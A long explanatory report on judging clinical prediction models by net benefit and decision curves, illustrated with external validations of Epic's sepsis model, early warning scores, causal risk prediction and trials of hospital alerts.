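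The survey used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, to read the papers. Its error bars account for the number of papers but not for any the model misread, so the percentages are less certain than they look. The large gap between accuracy and the proper scores would probably remain even after a fair number of such mistakes. A more important limitation is that many conference papers compare algorithms on standard data sets without suggesting that anyone act on the output. The survey is therefore good evidence about researchers' habits but weaker evidence about how companies and public bodies test the systems they deploy.

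### Does net benefit need a confidence interval?

The guidance conflicts on whether to report confidence intervals for clinical utility. Under TRIPOD+AI, researchers should report confidence intervals for their performance estimates, and Collins and colleagues count clinical utility as part of performance. Van Calster and colleagues recommend intervals for every measure except clinical utility, which they call a topic of recent debate.

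Vickers has taken both sides on confidence intervals for net benefit. The 2008 paper gives a method for calculating them and applies it to the prostate biopsy data. At a 15% threshold, the model's net benefit was 0.030 higher than that of biopsying every man, with a 95% interval from 0.017 to 0.049. Vickers and his co-authors took this to confirm the model's value. They recommended reporting intervals for the difference between two strategies at a few chosen thresholds, because bands around every line make a decision curve hard to read.

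Vickers now argues that confidence intervals and significance tests generally do harm in decision curve analysis. In his example, researchers validate a model on 600 men with raised PSA, a quarter of whom have high-grade prostate cancer. The model is almost perfectly calibrated and has an AUC of 0.76. At a 10% threshold, its net benefit is 0.1674, compared with 0.1574 for biopsying every man. The difference is equivalent to nine fewer biopsies per 100 men with no extra cancers missed.

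The difference is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058). Researchers would need a study four or five times as large to demonstrate it reliably. At a 7.5% threshold they would need about 12,000 men, and at 5% even 250,000 would be too few. In the meantime, urologists would have to choose between biopsying everyone and using the model, and the best estimate favours the model.

Other statisticians, including Kathleen Kerr, reply that policy makers need some measure of uncertainty, especially where the current policy is to treat nobody. Introducing a model there exposes people to a treatment they would otherwise have avoided. The 2008 paper makes a similar case for caution before doctors abandon a well-accepted practice. If an interval includes a real possibility of harm, Vickers would use the model while researchers collect more data.

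Value-of-information analysis puts a price on collecting more data. Let $D$ be the true difference in net benefit between the model and a biopsy for everyone, which the study estimates with some error. Someone who knew $D$ would use the model only if $D$ was positive. The average gain from that knowledge, called the expected value of perfect information, is

$$\text{EVPI}=E[\max(D,0)]-\max(E[D],0)$$

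In the example, the estimate of $D$ is 0.010, and the p value of 0.058 implies a standard error of about 0.0053. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the probability that the model is better than biopsying everyone is about 97%. The EVPI is about 0.00006 per man. For 100,000 men a year, settling the question for good would be worth about six more cancers found each year. A health service can compare that benefit, which the p value doesn't measure, with the cost of another study.

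Value-of-information methods are complicated, and few researchers have used them for prediction models. A simpler option is to report the probability that the model is the best strategy. If that probability comes from a single hospital's data, it covers only chance variation, as a confidence interval would, and leaves out the differences between hospitals, which were large for ADNEX.

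## What did validation and net benefit show about AI systems in use?

Outside researchers showed clearly how much a model's performance varies between hospitals when they tested products that hospitals had already installed. The most thoroughly tested is the Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm in the patient record software of the US company Epic Systems. It scores each hospital patient from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches the hospital's cut-off. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

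### The first version at Michigan

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which (7%) involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the hospital's cut-off, a score of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%).

Part of the gap comes from a disagreement about how to define sepsis. NHLBI, the US government's heart and lung institute, says the Michigan researchers used diagnostic criteria from two federal health agencies, whereas Epic's definition relied on treatment and care related to sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts Epic's analysis on its own terms but objects that billing codes define sepsis too imprecisely to matter to patients.

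The study's counts are enough to work out a net benefit, though the arithmetic below is not the researchers' own:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The PPV is 843/6,971, or 12.1%, and the sepsis rate among stays without an alert is 1,709/31,484, or 5.4%. At this cut-off, the alerts therefore beat both defaults only at thresholds between 5.4% and 12.1%. They suit staff who are willing to examine 8 to 18 patients to find one with sepsis.

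| Threshold | Net benefit, follow the alerts | Net benefit, act on all | Net benefit, act on none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0 |
| 8% | 0.008 | −0.015 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.004 | −0.037 | 0 |
| 15% | −0.006 | −0.098 | 0 |

At a 10% threshold, following the alerts has the same net benefit as finding four sepsis cases per 1,000 stays with no false alarms, whereas a perfect model would find 66.

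That is a poor result, but the range of thresholds where the alert is useful isn't unreasonable. An alert prompts someone to look at a patient, and many doctors would probably look at ten patients to find one with sepsis, which implies a threshold of 10%. Starting antibiotics based on the alert alone would call for a higher threshold. Some researchers have proposed a PPV of 60% as a reasonable balance between alert fatigue and better decisions. Anyone who insists on that figure has a threshold of 60% and would do better without the alarm.

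The calculation treats a whole stay as one case and covers only one cut-off, and a different cut-off would have a different useful range. It also counts an alert as a success even if the doctor has already ordered antibiotics. This is a serious limit, because only 183 of the 843 correct alerts, or one in 38 of all alerts, concerned patients who had not received antibiotics in time. If the purpose of the alarm is to find sepsis that doctors would otherwise treat late, it's worth following only for staff with a threshold below 2.6%.

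An AUC of 0.63 already indicated that the model was weak. Calculating net benefit also shows the range of thresholds at which it might still help, and that range is narrow enough for a hospital to check whether its staff use thresholds within it.

Later checks of this version had no better results. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters, in which the model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses.

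### Predictions made before anyone suspects sepsis

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured the same model three times on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis, to see how the timing of its scores affected the results. They first counted every score up to discharge, then only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and finally only scores from before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which suggests that the doctor already suspected sepsis. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

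| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV | Thresholds at which alerts beat both defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% | about 1% to 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% | about 4% to 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% | practically none |

In the last row, the PPV is the same as the overall sepsis rate, so the alerts were no better than picking patients at random. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered at least one of the four items before the criteria were met. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its apparent skill came from doctors' own decisions, a problem called label leakage.

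Leakage doesn't explain the whole drop. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, leaving out doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria to 0.51 for predictions made before treatment. Less information is available early in a stay.

Net benefit would not have uncovered this problem. A decision curve built on every score up to discharge would have shown the model to be useful over a respectable range of thresholds, because the calculation does not test which predictions should count as true positives. Kamran and colleagues exposed the problem by choosing which predictions to count, and the AUC was then enough to show it.

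### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses an ensemble of decision trees, and each hospital can retrain it on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained the model. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. Using only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The first version had failed that test at Michigan.

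To make the sites comparable, each site's cut-off was set so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. These cut-offs ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's could get very different results. The table also shows the net benefit at a 10% threshold, calculated from the published figures.

| Health system | AUC | Sepsis rate | PPV | Sepsis rate without an alert | Net benefit at t = 10% |
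|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 13% | 2.0% | 0.006 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 26% | 3.0% | 0.026 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.5% | 25% | 1.5% | 0.014 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 20% | 0.8% | 0.006 |

The sepsis model had its highest AUC at MetroHealth and its lowest at Michigan, yet its net benefit per patient was about the same at both. Sepsis was rare among MetroHealth's patients, most of whom stayed only a few hours, so even a perfect model could not have achieved a net benefit above 0.018 there. The model achieved about a third of the maximum net benefit at MetroHealth, about 40% in Oregon and at Emory, and only 15% at Michigan. A manager at MetroHealth who looked only at the AUC would greatly overestimate the alarm's benefit.

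Two features of the study probably make the model look better than it is. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour when the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that period. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. If they count as missed, as they would on a ward, sensitivity there falls from 60% to about 42%. The alerts were also live during the study. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis that the researchers used. Wong and colleagues raise this possibility, and note that the sepsis rate did not change after the new version arrived.

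### A decision curve for a product in use

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the second problem by running the new version silently, so that clinicians never saw the results. It scored patients in 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in 2024. The researchers ran a decision curve analysis and tested the model against three official definitions of sepsis. Sepsis-3 is the usual research definition and the one Epic trained on, SEP-1 is used for hospital quality reporting, and the Adult Sepsis Event (ASE) is used for public health surveillance.

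| Definition | Sepsis rate | AUC | PPV at the balanced cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| ASE | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The balanced cut-off gives the best trade-off between sensitivity and specificity, without accounting for harms. At that cut-off, the system would have flagged 21% of all encounters under Sepsis-3. Under SEP-1, the definition with the highest AUC, acting on alerts would have a higher net benefit than acting on no patients only at thresholds below 6.8%.

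The decision curves showed a net benefit only at low thresholds, where false alarms carry little weight. The benefit was higher under the SEP-1 and Sepsis-3 definitions than under ASE. No cut-off gave a PPV above 50%, even at scores that few patients reached, so the model could not provide a net benefit at thresholds above 50%.

It is harder to tell how much of this comes from the model's ranking and how much from its calibration. The scores are not probabilities, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. Dutta and colleagues call the calibration relatively poor. If the decision curve treats a score of 60 as a 60% risk, miscalibration causes some of the loss at higher thresholds, and a hospital could correct that by recalibrating the scores. Recalibration would not raise the PPV above its 50% limit.

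The study also shows how a mix of easy patients can inflate an AUC. Some 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, 10% had sepsis and the AUC was just 0.75. But the model has more to offer this second group. At a cut-off of 18, it flagged 36% of them with a sensitivity of 69%, which works out to a net benefit of 0.038 at a 10% threshold. For all encounters together, at the cut-off that catches 60% of cases, the figure is about 0.010. The group with the lower AUC gets nearly four times the net benefit per patient. (A hospital can't simply restrict the alarm to this group, since nobody knows at the first score who will be admitted.)

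### Counting patients or counting alerts

Most of these figures give each stay a single score, usually the highest before sepsis began, but ward staff see a new score every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) analysed 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals both by stay and by individual score. It used the second version without local retraining, and again clinicians didn't see the scores.

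When each stay was counted once, the AUC was 0.86 and the PPV 14.5%, or about six false alarms for each correct one. When the model was instead evaluated every hour on whether the patient would develop sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to 4%, or 24 false alarms for each correct one. Muting the alarm for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals do, lowered the AUC further, to 0.53, because an early false alarm can silence a later correct one.

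Tuttle and colleagues argue that the first method is biased towards the model. For a patient with sepsis, it uses only scores from the eight hours before onset, which leaves out false alarms from earlier in the stay. For a patient without sepsis, it uses the highest score of the entire stay, and these patients usually go home sooner, so their scores have less time to climb. The resulting AUC doesn't correspond to any decision a clinician makes.

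The size of the gap depends on the setting. Dutta and colleagues got an AUC of 0.84 for individual predictions with an eight-hour window, but their version had been retrained locally. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, tested undeployed research models on 40,132 intensive care admissions in Berlin. The AUC was about 0.67 whether they used each patient's peak score or every prediction, and 0.61 when they used a single prediction six hours before onset. The same models had reached 0.84 on American data.

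The net benefit of a sepsis alarm depends on whether it is calculated per patient or per alarm. In the Tufts data, 14.5% of flagged patients develop sepsis, so a doctor with a 10% threshold should use the alarm to put patients on a watchlist for the stay. The same doctor should not go to the bedside each time it sounds, because the probability of sepsis per alarm is 4%. Neither the AUC nor a decision curve can show which decision the hospital needs the alarm for.

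### Epic's other tools

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled 22 studies of five Epic products, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* gives the average AUC for each:

| Tool | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Deterioration Index (intensive care or death) | 0.79 |
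| End-of-Life Care Index | 0.76 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.70 |
| Sepsis | 0.65 |
| Patient no-show | 0.62 |

The averages were consistently lower than Epic's figures. For the sepsis, readmission and end-of-life tools, they fell below Epic's reported confidence intervals. Epic replied that most of the studies tested first-generation models and that hospitals can now adapt some current models to their own patients. The four-system validation of the new sepsis model supports that reply, at least for sepsis.

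A hospital can learn little from the table about which tools are most useful. Suppose one patient in five misses an appointment, and a clinic would phone five patients to catch one who would otherwise miss theirs. With the bell curves used earlier and good calibration, an AUC of 0.62 gives a net benefit of 0.034, equivalent to catching 34 missed appointments per 1,000 patients with no wasted calls. Then suppose 2% of ward patients deteriorate, and staff would check ten to find one. An AUC of 0.79 gives a net benefit of only 0.0014, or 1.4 patients per 1,000. The two net benefits can't be compared directly, because a deteriorating patient matters far more than an empty appointment slot, but a hospital could use each one to decide whether that tool is worth the effort.

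Good results with the Deterioration Index or competing scores may also depend on how staff respond to the score. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study of an alert that automatically called the hospital's emergency team and was associated with fewer inpatient deaths.

### A model that travelled well

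Sepsis Watch, developed at Duke University's health system, performed better in external validation than the first Epic model and most other systems. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on about 205,000 patients at four sites of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUC was between 0.906 and 0.960, with little variation between sites and patient groups.

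The area under the precision-recall curve, however, was only 0.177 to 0.252. This is roughly the average PPV across all levels of sensitivity, so at a typical cut-off about four in five alerts would be false. That is acceptable if staff are willing to examine ten patients to find one case, but not if they are willing to examine only three.

### Early warning scores in Denmark

Many hospitals already have a simpler alternative to sepsis alarms, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which nurses calculate from vital signs such as blood pressure and temperature. The preprint *Complex models, marginal benefits* compares NEWS with a machine learning model that also used laboratory results, age, sex and medical history. Both were used to predict death within 24 hours in 2.16 million admissions to 15 Danish hospitals from 2018 to 2023. The preprint also tests NEWS-Light, a version of NEWS that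 leaves out blood pressure and temperature.

A score that staff already use is hard to validate because their response to it can change the outcome. If a high NEWS brings doctors to the bedside and they save the patient, the score looks like a false alarm. The Danish researchers tried to correct for this by weighting patients according to how likely they were to receive treatment.

| Score | AUC |
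|---|---|
| Machine learning model | 0.932 |
| NEWS | 0.902 |
| NEWS-Light | 0.879 |

An increase in AUC from 0.902 to 0.932 is a solid improvement by the usual standards. In net benefit, however, the machine learning model's greatest advantage over NEWS at any threshold was 1.8 more deaths correctly identified per 10,000 patients, and NEWS beat NEWS-Light by at most 1.7. The AUC did not show how small these differences were. The researchers also estimate that NEWS-Light would save about three minutes per patient encounter, so the measurements it drops may not be worth the time on most wards.

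*The Lancet Digital Health* has since published the study, with slightly different numbers. Yesil (2026), in *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients*, reports the results by risk group:

| Patients | Machine learning model's gain over NEWS, per 10,000 | NEWS-Light's loss against NEWS, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.9 | not given |
| Low risk (NEWS 0 to 4) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| High risk (NEWS 7 or more) | 78.1 | 60.2 |

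Yesil concludes that hospitals should keep complex models for patients who are already unstable. The results partly support this, but selecting patients by their NEWS biases the comparison against NEWS. Everyone in the high-risk group has a score of 7 or more, so NEWS can do little to distinguish between them, while the other model can still use laboratory results and age. Staff also already watch these patients most closely, and a model can help the patients only if it changes what staff do next.

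The gain also depends heavily on the event. *Development and External Validation of the International Early Warning Score* describes a version of NEWS adjusted for age and sex, which its developers tested on emergency patients. The event was death at any time during the hospital stay, which happened to about 24 patients in 1,000. At a 5% threshold, the adjusted score identified 15% more of the deaths than NEWS with no extra false positives. That is about 36 more deaths identified per 10,000 patients, about twenty times the gain from the much more elaborate Danish model.

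### How few decision curves there are

The Danish researchers searched ten years of literature and found only one study that both validated an early warning score and measured its clinical utility for short-term deterioration. Teams led by Kamran, Wong, Dutta and Tuttle tested Epic's sepsis model, but only Dutta's team included a decision curve in its main article. None of the four asked clinicians what threshold they would accept for a sepsis alert, so even where the range of thresholds at which the model is useful is known, there is no good evidence on how many doctors' thresholds fall within it.

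## Does a positive net benefit mean better outcomes?

A decision curve shows the predicted net benefit of acting on a model's flags, usually based on past records in which nobody acted on them. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a systematic review, therefore treats net benefit as a measure of a model's potential impact. Evidence of actual impact has to come from studies comparing care with and without the model.

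Net benefit forecasts outcomes correctly only if staff follow the flags, treatment helps every true positive equally, and the records show what happens to untreated patients. In a hypothetical ward of 1,000 patients, a model flags 100. Without treatment, 40 of the flagged patients and 18 of the others will deteriorate. At a 20% threshold, the net benefit of treating the flagged patients is 40/1,000 − 60/1,000 × 1/4 = 0.025.

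### Staff may not follow the flag

Suppose staff treat only some of the flagged patients, without knowing which of them will deteriorate. True and false positives then shrink in the same proportion, and so does the net benefit. Staff may also have treated some of these patients before the model arrived. If they treated a share $f_0$ of the flagged patients before and a share $f_1$ afterwards, the model adds

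$$(f_1-f_0)\times\text{net benefit}$$

If doctors already treated 75 of the 100 and now treat all 100 because of the model, it adds 0.25 × 0.025, or about 0.006, to net benefit. Staff who are good at spotting the false alarms can gain more.

Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, pooled 122 controlled trials of on-screen advice to doctors, covering 1.2 million patients. In the typical control group, 39.4% of patients received the recommended care, and the advice raised that share by 5.8 percentage points on average. If the ward's staff responded to the model in the same way, the model would add only 0.0015. The systems ranged from allergy warnings to prediction rules, and a quarter of the trials reported gains of 10 points or more, so the average is a poor guide to any one alert. The gain was smaller in the 30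 trials that measured clinical results such as blood pressure control, where the share of patients reaching the target rose by a median of 0.3 points.

### Patients may not benefit equally

Net benefit counts every true positive as 1, however much the patient gains from treatment. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two groups of equal size, where half the people in each have a disease. On a 100-point scale of quality of life, treating someone with the disease adds 60 points in group 1 and 45 in group 2. Treating someone without it subtracts 4 points in group 1 and 3 in group 2, so both groups have the same treatment threshold, 6.25%. The model misses 10% of the cases in group 1 and 2% in group 2.

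| Group | Net benefit, model minus treating all | Change in quality of life per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0173 | −1.04 |
| 2 | +0.0227 | +1.02 |
| Both together | +0.0027 | −0.01 |

The model has the higher net benefit, but treating everyone gives a slightly better quality of life. When the groups are the same size, the two measures disagree only if group 2's gain in net benefit is between 1 and 1.33 times group 1's loss, and here it is 1.31 times. If the model does better than treating everyone within each group, unequal benefits can't reverse the result. Drawing a separate decision curve for each group is therefore a useful check, although Vickers and others have argued that subgroups usually have too few patients to support separate conclusions.

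Larger errors are possible when a high risk doesn't mean a large benefit from treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. ECMO may be futile for a patient with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a transplant, yet help a transplant recipient. A model that predicts death cannot distinguish these patients when both are at high risk.

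*Method for evaluating prediction models that apply the results of randomized trials* extends decision curve analysis by replacing a patient's risk with the difference between their risk with treatment and without it. If treating one patient does as much harm as $h$ events, doctors should treat anyone whose risk treatment would lower by more than $h$. A policy that treats a share $s$ of patients and lowers the event rate by $r$ has a net benefit of $r-hs$ per patient. Estimating $r$ requires outcome data from both treated and untreated patients, ideally from a randomised trial.

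### Past treatment turns correct warnings into false alarms

Now suppose the ward's records date from before the model, when doctors treated 75 of the 100 patients it would have flagged. Treatment prevents four in five deteriorations, so of the 30 treated patients who would have deteriorated without treatment, only 6 did. Of the 25 untreated patients, 10 deteriorated. The records therefore contain 16 true positives and 84 false positives, and the net benefit at a 20% threshold is 0.016 − 0.084/4 = −0.005.

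Calculated from these records, the model's net benefit is lower than that of treating nobody, because 24 correct warnings count as false alarms. The model's ranking of patients also looks weaker than it is, because the treated patients now resemble low-risk ones.

Models fitted to such records reproduce the error in their predictions. QRISK3, the successor to QRISK2, predicts the risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. According to *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020), its developers left out people who were already taking statins but ignored any statins that people started later. The predicted risks are therefore lower than the risks of people who never take the drug. English guidelines recommend considering statins above a risk of 10% (*A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*). Suppose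 a man's untreated risk is 11%, and 40% of similar people in the records started statins, which cut their risk by a quarter. The model would predict 9.9%, and his doctor might not offer him the drug.

Van Geloven and colleagues distinguish four quantities that developers may call "risk". If the ward's doctors began treatment before anyone had deteriorated, the same 100 flagged patients have four different risks:

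| Meaning of "risk" | Flagged patients |
|---|---|
| Deteriorating, whether treated or not | 16% |
| Deteriorating or needing treatment | 85% |
| Deteriorating before any treatment begins | 10% |
| Deteriorating if nobody ever treated them | 40% |

Each risk has its uses. A surgeon managing a waiting list for liver transplants may want to know the chance that a patient will die before receiving one, which is the risk in the third row. But van Geloven and colleagues argue that only the risk in the last row can guide the decision to treat, because the other three depend on how often doctors treated similar patients in the past. Once doctors change how they treat patients in response to those predictions, the predictions are no longer correct.

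### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

The remedy is to state which treatment a prediction assumes, such as "no treatment" or "treatment from today", and to test the prediction against outcomes under that treatment. For "no treatment", the simplest test uses only patients who went untreated, but doctors don't choose whom to treat at random, so these patients may differ from those who were treated.

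Suppose 50 of the 100 flagged patients are sicker, with a 60% risk of deteriorating if untreated, and the other 50 have a 20% risk. Doctors treat 45 of the sicker patients and 30 of the others. Of the 25 patients left untreated, 7 deteriorate (3 of the 5 sicker patients and 4 of the 20 others). That is 28%, compared with the 40% expected if none of the 100 were treated.

Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, correct for this by weighting. They stop following a patient when the patient's care departs from the stated treatment, and weight each remaining patient by one divided by the probability of remaining. On the ward, each of the 5 sicker untreated patients counts as 10 people and each of the 20 others as 2.5. The weighted number of deteriorations is 3 × 10 + 4 × 2.5 = 40 out of 100, which is correct. Keogh and van Geloven adapt calibration, AUC and the Brier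 score in this way, and the same weighted counts would give a net benefit of 0.025. The Danish comparison of early warning scores relied on a similar correction.

The method works only if some patients of every kind went untreated. If doctors had treated all 50 of the sicker patients, no weighting could recover their risk without treatment. The records must also contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and doctors often don't record their bedside impressions. If the ward's records didn't show who was sicker, the estimate would stay at 28%.

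Another approach is to take the effect of treatment from a trial. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Treatment Drop-in*, call this pragmatic and promising. Doctors treated 75 of the flagged patients, chosen at random, and 6 of them deteriorated. If a trial has shown that treatment prevents four in five deteriorations, 30 of the 75 would have deteriorated without it. Adding the 10 who deteriorated untreated gives 40 again. The estimate is accurate only to the extent that the trial's result applies to the ward's patients.

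Few researchers had tested such predictions when these methods appeared. Keogh and van Geloven cite a review that found 13 studies of prediction under a stated treatment, none of which had assessed how well the predictions performed.

### Self-fulfilling predictions

After deployment, a model's flags affect the outcomes, which can make a harmful model look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023; published in *Patterns* in 2025) gives the example of radiotherapy for patients with terminal cancer. A hospital wants to spare patients needless side effects, so it decides to treat only those likely to live longest. Its model predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and patients with fast-growing tumours no longer receive radiotherapy, even though those tumours respond better to radiation.

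Suppose 50 of 100 patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of those 50 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of the other 50, who have fast-growing tumours, 40% survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors out of 100 | 50 | 40 |
| AUC of the survival model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Ten more patients die, and the AUC rises because the patients the model marked as likely to die now die more often. A decision curve would not have revealed the harm either. The old records show 30 survivors and 20 deaths among the patients with slow-growing tumours. With survival as the event and a threshold of 50%, the model's net benefit is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, while treating everyone has a net benefit of zero. The calculation assumes that radiotherapy is worth giving to people who will survive, but radiotherapy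 helps only some of those who would die without it.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in a simple setting, where the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everybody or nobody:

| Patients treated under the model | Patients treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | None | Harm | Benefit |
| High risk | All | Benefit | Harm |
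| Good prognosis | None | Benefit | Harm |
| Good prognosis | All | Harm | Benefit |

Most sepsis alarms resemble the top row, except that doctors already treat some of the patients. If an alarm leads doctors to save high-risk patients, those patients' outcomes become more like those of low-risk patients, and the AUC falls. A hospital that withdrew the alarm for that reason would be removing a useful alarm. In simulations, the AUC of harmful models stayed the same or rose, sometimes by more than 0.1, even with ordinary treatment effects.

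Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, in the same setting, that a model can be well calibrated both before and after deployment only if deploying it changed no treatment that affects outcomes. If staff on the invented ward treat all 100 flagged patients, 8 deteriorate instead of the predicted 40, so the model is badly miscalibrated because it led to effective treatment. If the hospital recalibrated it on the new records, the flagged patients' predicted risk would fall to 8%, below the 20% threshold, and staff would stop treating them.

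Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, which gives randomly chosen doctors or wards access to the model and compares the outcomes of all their patients with those of patients under the other doctors or wards.

### Before-and-after studies

Hospitals more often compare outcomes before and after they switch a system on. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for COMPOSER, a sepsis model that alerts nurses in two emergency departments at UC San Diego. The study covered 5,065 sepsis patients from the 705 days before the alerts began and 1,152 from the 145 days afterwards. In-hospital deaths fell from 10.3% to 9.5%. A statistical model of earlier trends projected 11.4% without the alerts (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%), so the estimated effect is 1.9 points, or 22 deaths avoided.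 The projected rise from 10.3% to 11.4% accounts for more than half of that estimate.

Daily counts also provide a cruder check. Recorded sepsis cases rose from 7.2 to 7.9 a day, while sepsis deaths stayed at about 0.75 a day. Winter may explain the extra cases, or the alerts themselves may have added milder cases to the total, as with Epic's second version. The patients were about equally ill in the two periods, which makes the second explanation less likely.

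Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. Boussina and colleagues did not measure the effect on patients who turned out not to have sepsis, so their results omit the harm of false alarms, which is half of the net benefit calculation.

In 2026, researchers evaluated automatic alerts based on Epic's Deterioration Index at 11 hospitals in New Jersey. When a patient's score reached the highest risk category, the software notified the rapid response team, the hospital's emergency specialists. According to RWJBarnabas Health (2026), which runs the hospitals, the death rate among 23,132 high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Response teams attended 37.5% of high-risk stays, up from 25.3%, and transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

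The raw percentages imply 24% lower odds of death, but the reduction was 18% after adjusting for differences between patients. The hospitals also trained staff and raised awareness at the same time, and the senior researcher credits the improvement to "the partnership around the algorithm". The result is good evidence for the whole programme, but it can't show how many lives the score itself saved.

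*Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Verma and others in which mortality fell after a machine learning tool was introduced. When they compared this change with the trend among patients without the tool, the estimate of the tool's effect became imprecise and was compatible with no effect.

Researchers can also compare patients just above an alert's cut-off with patients just below it, who are nearly identical except for the alert. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used this design for the Deterioration Index on four wards of one hospital. Among patients near the cut-off, escalations such as emergency calls and intensive care transfers were less common in those who triggered the alert. This design is more convincing than a before-and-after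 comparison, but it provides little evidence about patients with much higher scores.

### Randomised trials

Alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, have had the most discouraging trial results. These alerts fire when a blood test shows a rise in creatinine, one of the criteria that define the condition, so most of them are correct. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* describes the first randomised trial, which had 1,201 patients in the alert group and 1,192 in usual care. Kidney function, dialysis and deaths after seven days did not differ between the groups.

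*Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* contrasts 10 non-randomised studies, 7 of which found better outcomes, with 3 randomised trials that found less benefit and some signs of harm. One trial found more deaths with alerts in non-teaching hospitals, though this subgroup result could be due to chance. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies of 41,837 patients and found that alerts were associated with less worsening of the injury and more dialysis, but not with fewer deaths. Even a correct alert does little for patients if doctors have no very effective treatment to give in response.

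Sepsis has such a treatment, and the results are better. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* summarises two randomised trials:

| Trial | Patients with sepsis | Time to antibiotics without the alert | With the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning flag plus a message to the pharmacist | 598 | 3.0 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Machine learning alert at a Thai hospital | 574 | 50 minutes | 46 minutes |

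The Thai model had an AUC of 0.93 but saved only four minutes because doctors there were already quick. The warning flag appears to have been Epic's sepsis score, which performed poorly at Michigan, but it saved about 40 minutes. Patients in the alert group spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group. The pharmacists' work may explain much of the improvement.

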